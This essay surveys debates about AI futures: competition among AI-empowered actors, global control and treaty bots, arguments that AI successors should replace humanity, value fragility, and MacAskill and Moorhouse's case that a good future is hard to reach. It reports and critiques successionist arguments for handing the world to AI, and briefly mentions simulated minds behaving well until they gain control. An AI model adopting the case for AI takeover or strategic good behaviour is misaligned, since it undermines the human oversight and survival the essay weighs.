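Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument point out that humans don't have to be competitive workers to keep their influence, since aligned AI systems could compete on their behalf. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a security guard to protect your children.

The reply assumes that people can make AI systems pursue their values as effectively as a rival's systems pursue the rival's. If alignment is harder for human values than for simpler goals, people will pay a price that their competitors don't. Even with perfect alignment, copying the winner fails in several cases:

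- Some values can't wait. People who want to enjoy life now, or to keep fragile human bodies safe, must spend resources that their rivals can invest.
- Some strategies are unacceptable to anyone with decent values. If lying, tyranny or cruelty to workers gives an advantage, decent competitors will have to do without it.
- Caution costs time. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, those who stop to think about what they want will get fewer of them.
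- Keeping one's values is expensive. An owner who doesn't care what her descendants or her AI systems come to want can save the cost of checking.
- Some rivals like waste. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, which would be pointless for anybody who had plans for the galaxy.

Carlsmith thinks locusts are the most worrying case, though he admits it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the values best suited to beating all others. Real competition might never produce such values. But he also sees steady pressure towards them, since a mind that comes to love power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it for something else.

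How much locusts could take depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk thinks it about 80% likely that whoever reached a star system first could defend it with few resources, and so that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter grants that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about how such wars would go, given that nobody has fought one.

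### Stopping the selection

Some competition, such as an arms race or a wasteful scramble for space, leaves every competitor worse off. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases because everyone involved would welcome a binding agreement.

Advanced AI might make such agreements easier to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that rivals build to carry out a deal and that neither side can later corrupt. A rival might hide a flaw in the design, so the less skilled side could build the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot.

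Agreements don't work on locusts, because they don't want to stop. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial control over competition, at least enough to prevent anyone from creating such minds or letting them grow powerful. Bostrom's 2004 paper suggests that a singleton could use taxes, subsidies and laws to make the activities people value profitable. The timing of its intervention would matter. In the growth example, a singleton that acted in the first fifty years would face a group with about 1% of all resources, but after two centuries that group would own nearly everything.

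Control of this kind would have to apply in every country, since minds banned in one could multiply in another. It would also have to cover private computers, where anyone might secretly create a million minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories. This could protect people's privacy, but whoever decided what counted as a crime would still have enormous power.

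Carlsmith compares the most extreme kind of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A world that stops new competitors from growing may also block better ideas and stagnate, like a trade run by a guild. People who support control usually imagine the version they favour, but they may get a tyranny. A civilisation that had restrained its own competition could also lose to power-hungry aliens if any exist nearby, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for this to matter.

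These dangers are a reason to forbid as little as possible. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested allowing every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said someone would first have to work through all the other ways decent competitors might lose.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a bargain for sharing the world. Digital minds that benefit enormously from resources would get 99.99% of them, and humans would get 0.01%. Total well-being would be almost as high as if the digital minds had everything. Humans might find the deal more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because the digital economy would be so rich. The main difficulty is enforcing the bargain once humans are vastly outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it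 and who will design their successors to want the same.

Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. Humanity's safety would then depend on those preferences lasting through every later generation of minds, including those that no human helped to design.

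## Would replacement by a successor be a loss?

Many people would call the end of humanity a catastrophe whatever came afterwards. Others think that the right successors would make it a success. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The value of a life doesn't depend on its species, or on whether its brain consists of neurons or chips.
- Artificial successors could have much more of what makes life valuable than humans have, and could get it from the same resources.
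- People should give later generations a much better world if doing so would cost them comparatively little.
- Humanity may therefore hand the world over to such successors, and perhaps should.

### The advocates

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case in *Mind Children* (1988) that little would be lost if intelligent machines replaced us, because they could remember almost everything about us. He thought of the machines as humanity's offspring, who would support their ageing parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while biological people faded away.

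Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has defended succession in talks since 2023. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Someone could accept all four premises and still think succession would be terrible, just as people accept that they will die without thinking it good. On whether succession would be good, Sutton says mainly that we can choose to see AI systems as offspring and take pride in them.

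Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, is more selective. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports on his idea of a "worthy successor", which would have to exceed humanity in moral value as well as capability. In his podcast series on the subject, which includes The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he asks researchers which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Samuel's *Inside the movement of AI successionists* describes a fringe but growing movement and an invitation-only symposium where its supporters argued for deliberately building such an AI.

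In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a milder proposal that humanity give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that are aligned, coherent and well tested, and whose values change as they reflect. People could live on under this arrangement, so it is closer to benign rule than to replacement. But an AI free to revise its values might eventually come to agree with the successionists.

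### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Shiller (2017), works through the premises in the most detail. Shiller assumes that people will learn to build minds with consciousness, creativity, the capacity for love and anything else that matters morally. He also assumes that designers could leave out many of the faults humans have inherited. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life pleasant, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

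Shiller's moral argument starts from a principle that most people accept: we shouldn't make ourselves better off if future generations would lose far more than we gain. Overheating the planet by burning fuel would violate this principle. But a different energy policy would change who meets whom, and so who is born. The people living on the hotter Earth in 2200 wouldn't have existed without the fuel-burning policy, so if their lives were worth living, it wouldn't have harmed any of them. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to less well-being overall than another policy would have. Shiller argues that if lower well-being counts against a choice that decides who will exist, higher well-being should count in favour of one.

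He adds that most large policies do some harm in the distant future as well as some good. A morality that counted only the harm would forbid almost all of them.

If all this is right, then once people can design minds with much better lives than ours, and sustain them with less land and energy, the same resources would do more good supporting these successors than supporting humans. Shiller concludes that we should then "engineer the extinction of the human race".

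He imagines each generation having fewer children, without force or suicide, until the last humans have only their artificial progeny for company. Anyone who wanted a child could still have one. He leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by refusing to be replaced.

Shiller considers three objections to replacement. The first is that hardship makes life richer. Shiller replies that designers could give the successors the right amount of hardship, which is unlikely to be the amount that humans happen to have. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. Shiller replies that human bodies would still need food and space that artificial minds could do without. The third is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that designed minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

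Shiller's condition that we must lose comparatively little by being replaced is a weaker point in his argument. Someone who spends forty years restoring a cathedral, or recording the last speakers of a language, usually hopes that later people will care. A comfortable old age among friendly machines might not make up for knowing that there will soon be no people left to do so. The loss could be large even if Shiller is right that attachment to our own species is a bias, like attachment to a race or sex, because people can lose a great deal when they lose something they had no good reason to love.

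He accepts that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They have several to choose from.

### If nobody is there to enjoy it

Successors without consciousness would have no joys or sorrows, so on most views their well-being could not justify replacing anyone. Shiller assumes, with only a brief defence, that machines can be conscious. Artificial parts already imitate some of what neurons do, increasingly well. If people combined enough of them in the right structure, the result should act as we do. He thinks there would then be strong pressure to believe that it also feels, though he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether it does.

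Doubts about AI consciousness can also rest on an unrealistic picture of AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect little value from unaligned AI because they imagine a machine that wants only paperclips. Real systems might be less alien, and some might have richer experiences than ours.

How much it matters that artificial minds might not be conscious depends on how one handles risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Earth could support either 8 billion people with an average well-being of 6 out of 10, or 80 billion artificial minds with an average of 9 if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't. The total would be 48 billion points for the people and 720 billion for the minds if they are conscious. Someone who wanted the highest expected total would replace humanity if the minds had more than a 1 in 15 chance of being conscious. If that chance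 were 10%, they would replace humanity despite a 90% chance that nobody would feel anything afterwards.

Even this gambler has a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the successor minds would be conscious, civilisation will last a million years, and a century of research would settle the question. Replacing humanity now gives an expected 648 billion points at any one time. Waiting, and replacing humanity only if the minds are conscious, gives about 653 billion, because humanity survives if they aren't. The century of delay lowers the average by only about 0.06 billion, roughly an eightieth of what the knowledge adds. If no amount of research could settle the question, this reason to wait disappears and the gambler faces the original bet.

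### How fragile is value?

Conscious successors might still care about the wrong things. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its rulers inherit human morals in detail. He doesn't object to strange beings with pleasures we couldn't understand, and says the future will look like that if things go well. He worries that most departures from human values would produce something dull instead.

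Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or friendship, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, would shut itself in its own experience machine. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only these.

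Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to see its goals as mistaken, because it would judge them by those same goals. He describes human boredom as a habit that evolution happened to give us. Most possible minds, he argues, would explore only until further exploration stopped being useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

A toy example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a future's value is its amount of pleasure *multiplied* by its amount of novelty, and a superintelligence has ten units of effort to divide between them.

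| What the superintelligence aims for | Pleasure | Novelty | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Both, but slightly too much pleasure | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Pleasure only | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Getting the balance slightly wrong reduces the value by 4%, while leaving out novelty reduces it to zero. If value were instead the *sum* of pleasure and novelty, all three futures would score 10 and value would not be fragile. The essay's three examples all leave something out, and they persuade only readers who think no amount of bliss can make up for what is missing.

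*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes a related point from the researcher Katja Grace. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Successors that learned their values from human examples might likewise get many details slightly wrong without missing anything vital.

The best general argument for fragility is that goals which agree in familiar cases can diverge when a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities, a problem called extremal Goodhart. In ordinary cities, the number of concerts probably rises and falls with how much people enjoy music, but a superintelligence that maximised concerts across a galaxy might fill it with loudspeakers playing to empty halls. Carlsmith thinks this argument makes fragility plausible but doesn't prove it, since nobody has shown when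 and why the goals diverge.

*Paperclips can't fight back* is more hopeful. It argues that many final goals would lead a competent agent to spread intelligence through the universe and preserve individuality, since intelligent helpers are useful for almost any purpose. But helpers valued only for their usefulness have no protection against being replaced by something more useful. Music and play might be among the first things lost, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of competition.

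### Can we trust human values either?

Carlsmith asks why the argument for fragility should apply only to machines. If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, other people may be as dangerous as AI. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, two of the outcomes that *Value is Fragile* calls worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

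Carlsmith says that nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that everyone would come to agree after enough reflection. Pessimists about AI often say that no fact about the world corrects a mind that reasons its way to strange values, and if they are right, no such fact would correct a person either. Two people who both set out to maximise pleasure might settle on slightly different definitions of it and find each other's ideal universe worthless.

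Taken to its conclusion, this line of thought would lead each of us to trust only our present self, because a book or a love affair might change our values tomorrow. Carlsmith calls such distrust a deeper atheism than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky has some faith in human hearts. Carlsmith doesn't accept it. He thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips.

He himself argues that human societies have never relied on everyone having the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so people don't have to depend on what a neighbour would do with absolute power. A future that no single agent controls therefore looks safer, but dividing power isn't enough by itself. If the world were divided among machines that made only staples, thumbtacks and paperclips, power would be balanced but nothing of value would exist. Those who care about good things need enough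 power to protect them, though not all of it.

One reader of the essay objected that if agents with different values were dangerous simply by existing, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, yet few people expect they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a fair point about newcomers who trade with us and live under the same laws, but it is less reassuring about successors who no longer need us.

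Doubts about human values weaken one argument against succession, which assumes that a future run by our great-grandchildren would be good. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad similarly question whether AI should follow human preferences at all, given that some humans are sadists. But these doubts don't show that artificial successors would do better, and on most accounts those successors would start out much less like us than our great-grandchildren will.

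### Christiano on good successors

In a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked which machines would be good successors. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary, explains that he separates two properties that people often confuse. One is being a moral patient, which means that the AI can suffer or flourish and deserves concern. The other is having desirable preferences, which means that we'd be glad to see the AI get what it wants. A machine that suffered terribly when it had too few paperclips would deserve some sympathy, but its suffering would not be a reason to give it control of the galaxy.

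Christiano thinks people confuse the two because they compare AI to children, who share our biology and grow up among us. He finds corporations at least as good a comparison, since people also create them and they can become very powerful while remaining mostly indifferent to humans. AI successors might write new kinds of poetry, but they might also resemble a company that keeps expanding after automating every job.

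He does think that some unaligned AIs could be good successors, and he illustrates this with a scheme he admits is implausible. People would simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then test whether its members were "nice" and, if so, tell them about the real world and give them control of it. Because the simulated people would run on computers, they could think much faster than us and survive disasters that would kill us. They might also find it easier to build AI safely.

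To pass the test, a civilisation would itself have to be willing to give a simulated civilisation control when the alternative was a serious risk of extinction. Christiano relies on the golden rule. We might be the simulated civilisation in somebody else's test, and if nice civilisations help only one another, being nice could be in our interest as well as right.

The scheme has many practical problems. The simulated people could suffer, and billions might live and die before anyone judged them. They might also work out that they were being watched and behave well until they had control. And the judges would assess their civilisation before it had to build advanced AI of its own, so they would have to predict its most important decision.

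Some readers have objected that a successor whose conduct we would approve of is aligned with us in every way that matters, even if nobody designed it to be. This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano uses the word to describe what an AI is trying to do for its makers, and a mind could be kind, curious and just without trying to do anything for them.

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned successor that was probably good, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI because it keeps other options open. People with aligned AI could still decide to hand over the world five hundred years from now, but they couldn't undo a handover once it had happened. This is the main answer to successionists who want a handover soon, and it doesn't depend on claiming that humans are special. Christiano regards a good successor as a possible Plan B in case alignment proves too hard.

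### Living people and the human prejudice

The argument for succession compares the well-being of those who might live later, but people alive now have a different kind of claim. A landlord may not kill his tenants to replace them with others who would be much happier and use less heating. On this view, no gain elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a person's right to go on living.

Shiller respects such claims by ruling out force, but a handover could still wrong people without violence. Suppose 70% of voters choose to give an AI civilisation final power. The other 30% haven't consented, and neither have the children. If the successors then buy up farmland until people can't afford food, those who never consented suffer from a handover that was voluntary only for the majority. A handover that wronged nobody would need near-unanimous consent, or it would have to give those who refused guarantees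 that the successors could never withdraw.

A different objection is that humans are entitled to favour humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He denied that such loyalty is like racism, because racists usually feel they must add a further claim, such as that the other race is less intelligent, and those claims are false. In much of our moral life, "She's a human being" is a reason by itself. He also didn't think the universe has a point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, so he thought we have to judge from our own.

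Williams imagines fair-minded, benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that things would go better without us. A strict utilitarian might have to help the aliens. Williams thinks the sensible question at that point would be which side you are on.

The example is most convincing as a defence of resistance, because it gives people a reason to fight those who would remove them but no guidance if they are happy to leave. Loyalty also has limits. Favouring humanity wouldn't justify making conscious machines miserable, just as favouring one's family doesn't justify torturing the neighbours. Moravec could also appeal to loyalty, since if the machines are our children, parents who favour their own will want them to inherit.

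Whether replacement by a successor would be a loss depends on what people value. A successor civilisation running in a data centre would not preserve human bodies, or a nation's songs sung by people who grew up with them, but it might contain more curiosity and kindness than ours. A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* compares us with Neanderthals and doubts that history became much less valuable when they disappeared, though this is an easy judgement for a human to make because our species replaced them.

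### Three successions compared

We can tell these objections apart by changing one feature at a time. In the first case, conscious successors with wonderful lives kill every human being. In the second, the same successors take over after every human being has freely agreed, and the last people live out their lives in comfort. The third is like the second, except that the successors aren't conscious, though they still write symphonies and prove theorems.

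| View | Conscious successors kill humanity | Conscious successors, voluntary handover | Unconscious successors, voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being is all that matters | Approves if there is no gentler way and the gain is large enough | Approves | Condemns |
| Shiller's argument | Condemns | Approves | Gives no reason to do it |
| Living people have rights that gains to others can't outweigh | Condemns | Permits | Permits |
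| Loyalty to humanity matters for its own sake | Condemns | Regrets, and may condemn | Regrets, and may condemn |
| Intelligence is valuable for its own sake | May approve | Approves | Approves |

The first two cases differ only in whether people are killed. In the invented example above, killing 8 billion people halfway through their lives would subtract about 24 billion points once, while the successors would gain 672 billion in every generation. Someone who counts only the total would prefer the gentle handover, but would choose the massacre over no succession. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

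The second and third worlds differ only in whether the successors are conscious. In both, everyone agreed and nobody suffered, so rights don't distinguish them. Someone who thinks the third is a disaster must therefore believe that a future can be bad without wronging anyone. Loyalty to humanity doesn't explain the difference well either, since humans vanish in both.

The third case is acceptable only under the view in the last row of the table. *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism, argues against maximising any single measure of this kind, whether intelligence, complexity or entropy. One of its readers agreed that if the mathematics favours a cloud of uniform gas, the mathematics is wrong. The same reader would still gladly replace many forests with better ones whose wolves and bears never attacked humans, but would keep some because variety has value.

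None of the rows covers Yudkowsky's worry, because the cases don't specify what the successors want. He could welcome the second case if the successors had inherited sympathy and boredom, but consider it a catastrophe if each of them relived the same perfect afternoon forever.

The people agreeing to the handover might also be unable to tell the second case from the third. In both, they would meet machines that described their inner lives in moving detail, but in the third they would be giving up the world in the mistaken belief that those machines had feelings. A patient hasn't properly consented to an operation if her doctor misdescribed it. Those who care most about rights may therefore object to the third case after all, unless the people in it knew that their successors might feel nothing and went ahead anyway.

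## Is a safe and abundant future close to the best possible one?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could avoid every disaster described so far and still achieve only a small fraction of the value of the best future it could reach. They argue that this could be true even if nobody seizes power, people stay in charge of their own affairs, and superintelligent machines make everyone rich, healthy and free. Most people would probably say that such a future was about as good as possible.

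### Measuring futures by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles between extinction, which scores 0, and the best feasible future, which scores 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To score any other future *F*, imagine a choice between having *F* for certain and a gamble with a probability *p* of the best feasible future and 1 − *p* of near-term extinction. The score is the *p* at which the two options are equally good:

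*v*(*F*) = *p*.

A future that scores at least 0.5 is mostly-great, and one that scores at least 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia". The scale leaves out moral views on which some futures can't be compared, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. If this future isn't mostly-great, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting this future for certain.

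Few people would want to toss that coin, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their view isn't intuitively obvious. But they are asking which prospect is more valuable, not whether anyone may take the gamble. A note in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

### How a single flaw could lose most of the value

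Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. Many moral views hold that something is also badly wrong with today's world, though they disagree about what. An environmentalist points to vanishing species, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a defender of animals to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. Wealth hasn't solved these problems, and it has made factory farming worse by increasing demand for meat.

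The common-sense utopia could have a similar flaw in how it treats digital minds. They hardly suffer there, but their owners might still treat them as software, switching them off after each task and giving them much poorer lives than they could have had. If death is bad in itself, or if owning a person is wrong however content the person is, this would be a moral disaster. But no policy is safe on every reasonable moral view. Giving digital minds full voting rights has the opposite danger, since they could soon outvote humans, as described earlier. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might then see almost everything worthwhile disappear.

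Population size raises the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can support either 100 billion people with a well-being of 90 each or 10 trillion people with a well-being of 10. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the small population scores 9 trillion and the large one 100 trillion, so choosing the small one loses 91% of the possible value. A critical-level view counts only the part of each person's well-being above a threshold and subtracts any shortfall. If the threshold is 20, the small population scores 7 trillion, while the large one, which the total view prefers, scores minus 100 trillion.

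In the common-sense utopia, people have settled for a population that is small by cosmic standards. Its citizens would have no reason to object, and the other people they might have created can't object because they never exist.

These examples show that a society could make an enormous mistake that none of its citizens noticed, and that getting richer wouldn't correct it. They don't prove that the common-sense utopia is flawed, because whether each one describes a real flaw depends on a disputed moral view.

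### Multiplying five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the overall value low. They compare this to a person who has good friends, money and an interesting job but suffers from severe depression.

Their toy model is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that none affects the others. Each factor averages 1/2, so the average value of a future is

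(1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32, or about 3% of the maximum.

The share of futures that reach at least half the maximum is

1 − ½ × [1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)²/2 + (ln 2)³/6 + (ln 2)⁴/24] ≈ 0.00075,

or about 1 in 1,330. Half the maximum is a somewhat harsher test than the definition of a mostly-great future, because even a future at the 99.99th percentile scores only about 0.64 in this model. Measured against that, about 1 future in 160 gets halfway.

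The result depends heavily on how the factors combine.

| Factors | Average value | Futures that reach half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Five, multiplied, independent | 3% | 0.08% |
| Five, multiplied, always equal to one another | 17% | 13% |
| Five, averaged, independent | 50% | 50% |
| Ten, multiplied, independent | 0.1% | About 4 in a billion |

If the factors are added instead of multiplied, value is no longer fragile, as in the earlier example of pleasure and novelty, and half of all futures reach at least half of the best possible value. If the factors are multiplied but move together, the average value of a future rises from 3% to 17% of the best possible, even though no single factor does better on average. Real factors probably would move together to some extent, since a society that thinks carefully about population is more likely to think carefully about digital minds.

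The model also scores every possible future above zero, even though a galaxy full of miserable digital minds would be worse than an empty one. The 3% is therefore too optimistic in one way and perhaps too pessimistic in another, and it is a poor guide to the actual value of the future.

Shulman objected to using such a model to decide what to work on because, if value is extremely fragile, people who fix one factor will still get many others wrong, and the future will still be a near-total failure. He thinks much more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, for example because better reasoning and bargaining lead people to good outcomes, but where a permanent dictatorship could prevent this.

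MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors but may not be if there are five. The arithmetic supports both of them. Perfecting one factor always doubles the average value, but this raises it from 3% to 6% with five factors and only from 0.1% to 0.2% with ten.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as mostly-great, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. They ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On a fussy view, the probability might be under 1%.

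The total view is fussy because it sets no upper limit on value. Twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. The authors estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, five times the figure in the earlier discussion of permanent disempowerment. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough for a near-best future either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the very best uses of matter and energy to produce far more value than almost any others, so a civilisation would have to find those uses and repeat them nearly everywhere. Part of their evidence is people's reports of their best experiences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill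 doubt he meant it. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such reports are weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but they make it plausible that a few kinds of experience are much better than the rest.

Someone could avoid these demands by holding that value has an upper limit, so that extra galaxies full of happy lives eventually add almost nothing. Whether this view is easygoing depends on the limit.

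| View | What a mostly-great future requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no upper limit | Using nearly all reachable resources in nearly the best way | Fussy |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Much the same, because humanity can change the total only slightly | Fussy |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost no bad things anywhere | Fussy |
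| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | Comfortably more good than bad | Easygoing |

The second row relies on the fact that a gradually flattening curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If the universe already contains countless other civilisations, everything humanity could ever do covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, so doubling our contribution roughly doubles its value.

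Under the third row's assumption, the common-sense utopia, which needs only one star system, gets at least halfway to the limit on goodness. One star system's worth of bad things would then get at least halfway to an equal limit on badness. If a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy put one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources into something bad, it would contain that many bad things, and its total score would fall to a half or less.

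On the view in the last row, the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit is applied, so a future can contain many bad things and still be mostly great. But if a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. They add that human extinction may be preferable on a view of this kind if it has no lower limit, because even a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a good chance of a wonderful one.

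One reader suggested multiplying people's average well-being by a function of their number that gradually levels off, so that one more happy galaxy would make little difference. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but said that the view must still be applied only to humanity's contribution and would probably favour extinction.

The arguments against easygoing views are good, but fussy views have consequences that are just as hard to accept. If value has no limit, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this harder to accept than the problem of the million galaxies can reasonably keep an easygoing view. Counting how many kinds of view are fussy doesn't settle which view is right.

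In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person who is unsure which of three views is right averages their scores. She gives equal credence to one view that scores the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two that score it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia narrowly counts as mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the assumption behind this calculation, which is that all three views attach equal importance to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to find that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the equal-importance assumption, this discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of what it was, though it gave nobody a reason to doubt that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence, which makes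 the combined verdict fussier.

### Would people with power aim for the good?

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but there are thousands of aircraft because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, asks whether people would aim for a near-best future in the same way. In the best case, most people with power would work out what is good and want to bring it about. Some readers of early drafts thought even a world dictator would probably do this under the right conditions.

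People already agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty, just as the two kinds of utilitarian discussed earlier would disagree about what to do if they had unlimited power. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views may grow as they do more, like the distance between two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions.

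Past moral progress gives some hope, though Forethought warns that people who judge the past by modern values will naturally find that history has moved towards those values. Some of that progress came from victims who organised and protested. Chickens can't organise or protest, and designers could create digital servants who never wanted to.

Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and they might understand ethics better than any human. But people would still have to want to act on their advice. Suppose your adviser tells you that, after a million years of thought, you would conclude that the money for your partner's birthday present should go to strangers. You might believe the adviser and buy the present anyway. The adviser might also be unable to explain the argument in terms you could understand, just as you would struggle to explain online privacy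 to a Sumerian priest.

Today's billionaires offer little evidence that great wealth makes people more generous because they run out of things to buy for themselves. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Advanced technology would also give selfish people more to spend money on, such as longer lives, copies of themselves or a collection of galaxies.

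Forethought's main argument covers both the possibility that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks and the possibility that none do. If such truths exist, reflection may lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth could be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If they don't exist, there is no single set of moral beliefs for reflection to lead people to, and even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could end up wanting different worlds.

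This is a strong reason not to count on convergence, but it doesn't rule it out. Moral truths might be less strange than the argument requires. Forethought also considers the possibility that anyone who has a pleasant experience can recognise its value from the experience itself, in which case very different minds could come to agree.

### Trade between moral views

A near-best future might not require most people to agree. Suppose nearly everyone would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a small minority holds the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Because the two groups want different things, each would get almost everything it wanted. Forethought thinks this kind of bargain is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

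Superintelligence could make such bargains easier. AI delegates could search for deals that no human would think of, and enforce contracts between groups that don't trust each other. Some groups could also use the same resources to get what they each want. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they might create minds that are both blissful and wise.

Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, though either could make a good deal with an environmentalist who wants some galaxies left alone.

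How much supporters of the right view would achieve then depends largely on what they own at the start. Forethought makes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is an altruist of this kind, altruists would make up about 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies. If all the competitors are equally rich and nobody gains from trade, the altruists would get about 1% of those galaxies. If the altruists also all hold the right view and the other uses are worth nothing, the future would be worth about 1% of the best feasible one.

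Concentrated power would make things worse, because a dozen rulers are less likely than billions of people to include anyone with the right view. Majority rule is also risky, because voters could ban something that they don't care about but that a minority correctly regards as the most valuable thing in the world.

### How threats could destroy the gains

The ability to bargain also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to breed and mistreat billions of animals unless Bob hands over half his galaxies. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she uses the galaxies for something he considers worthless. In both cases, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

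Even rare threats could do great damage. Suppose that a given amount of resources can produce a hundred times as much harm as good. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good they could do with the other 99%. People with the right moral view might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to those who were more willing.
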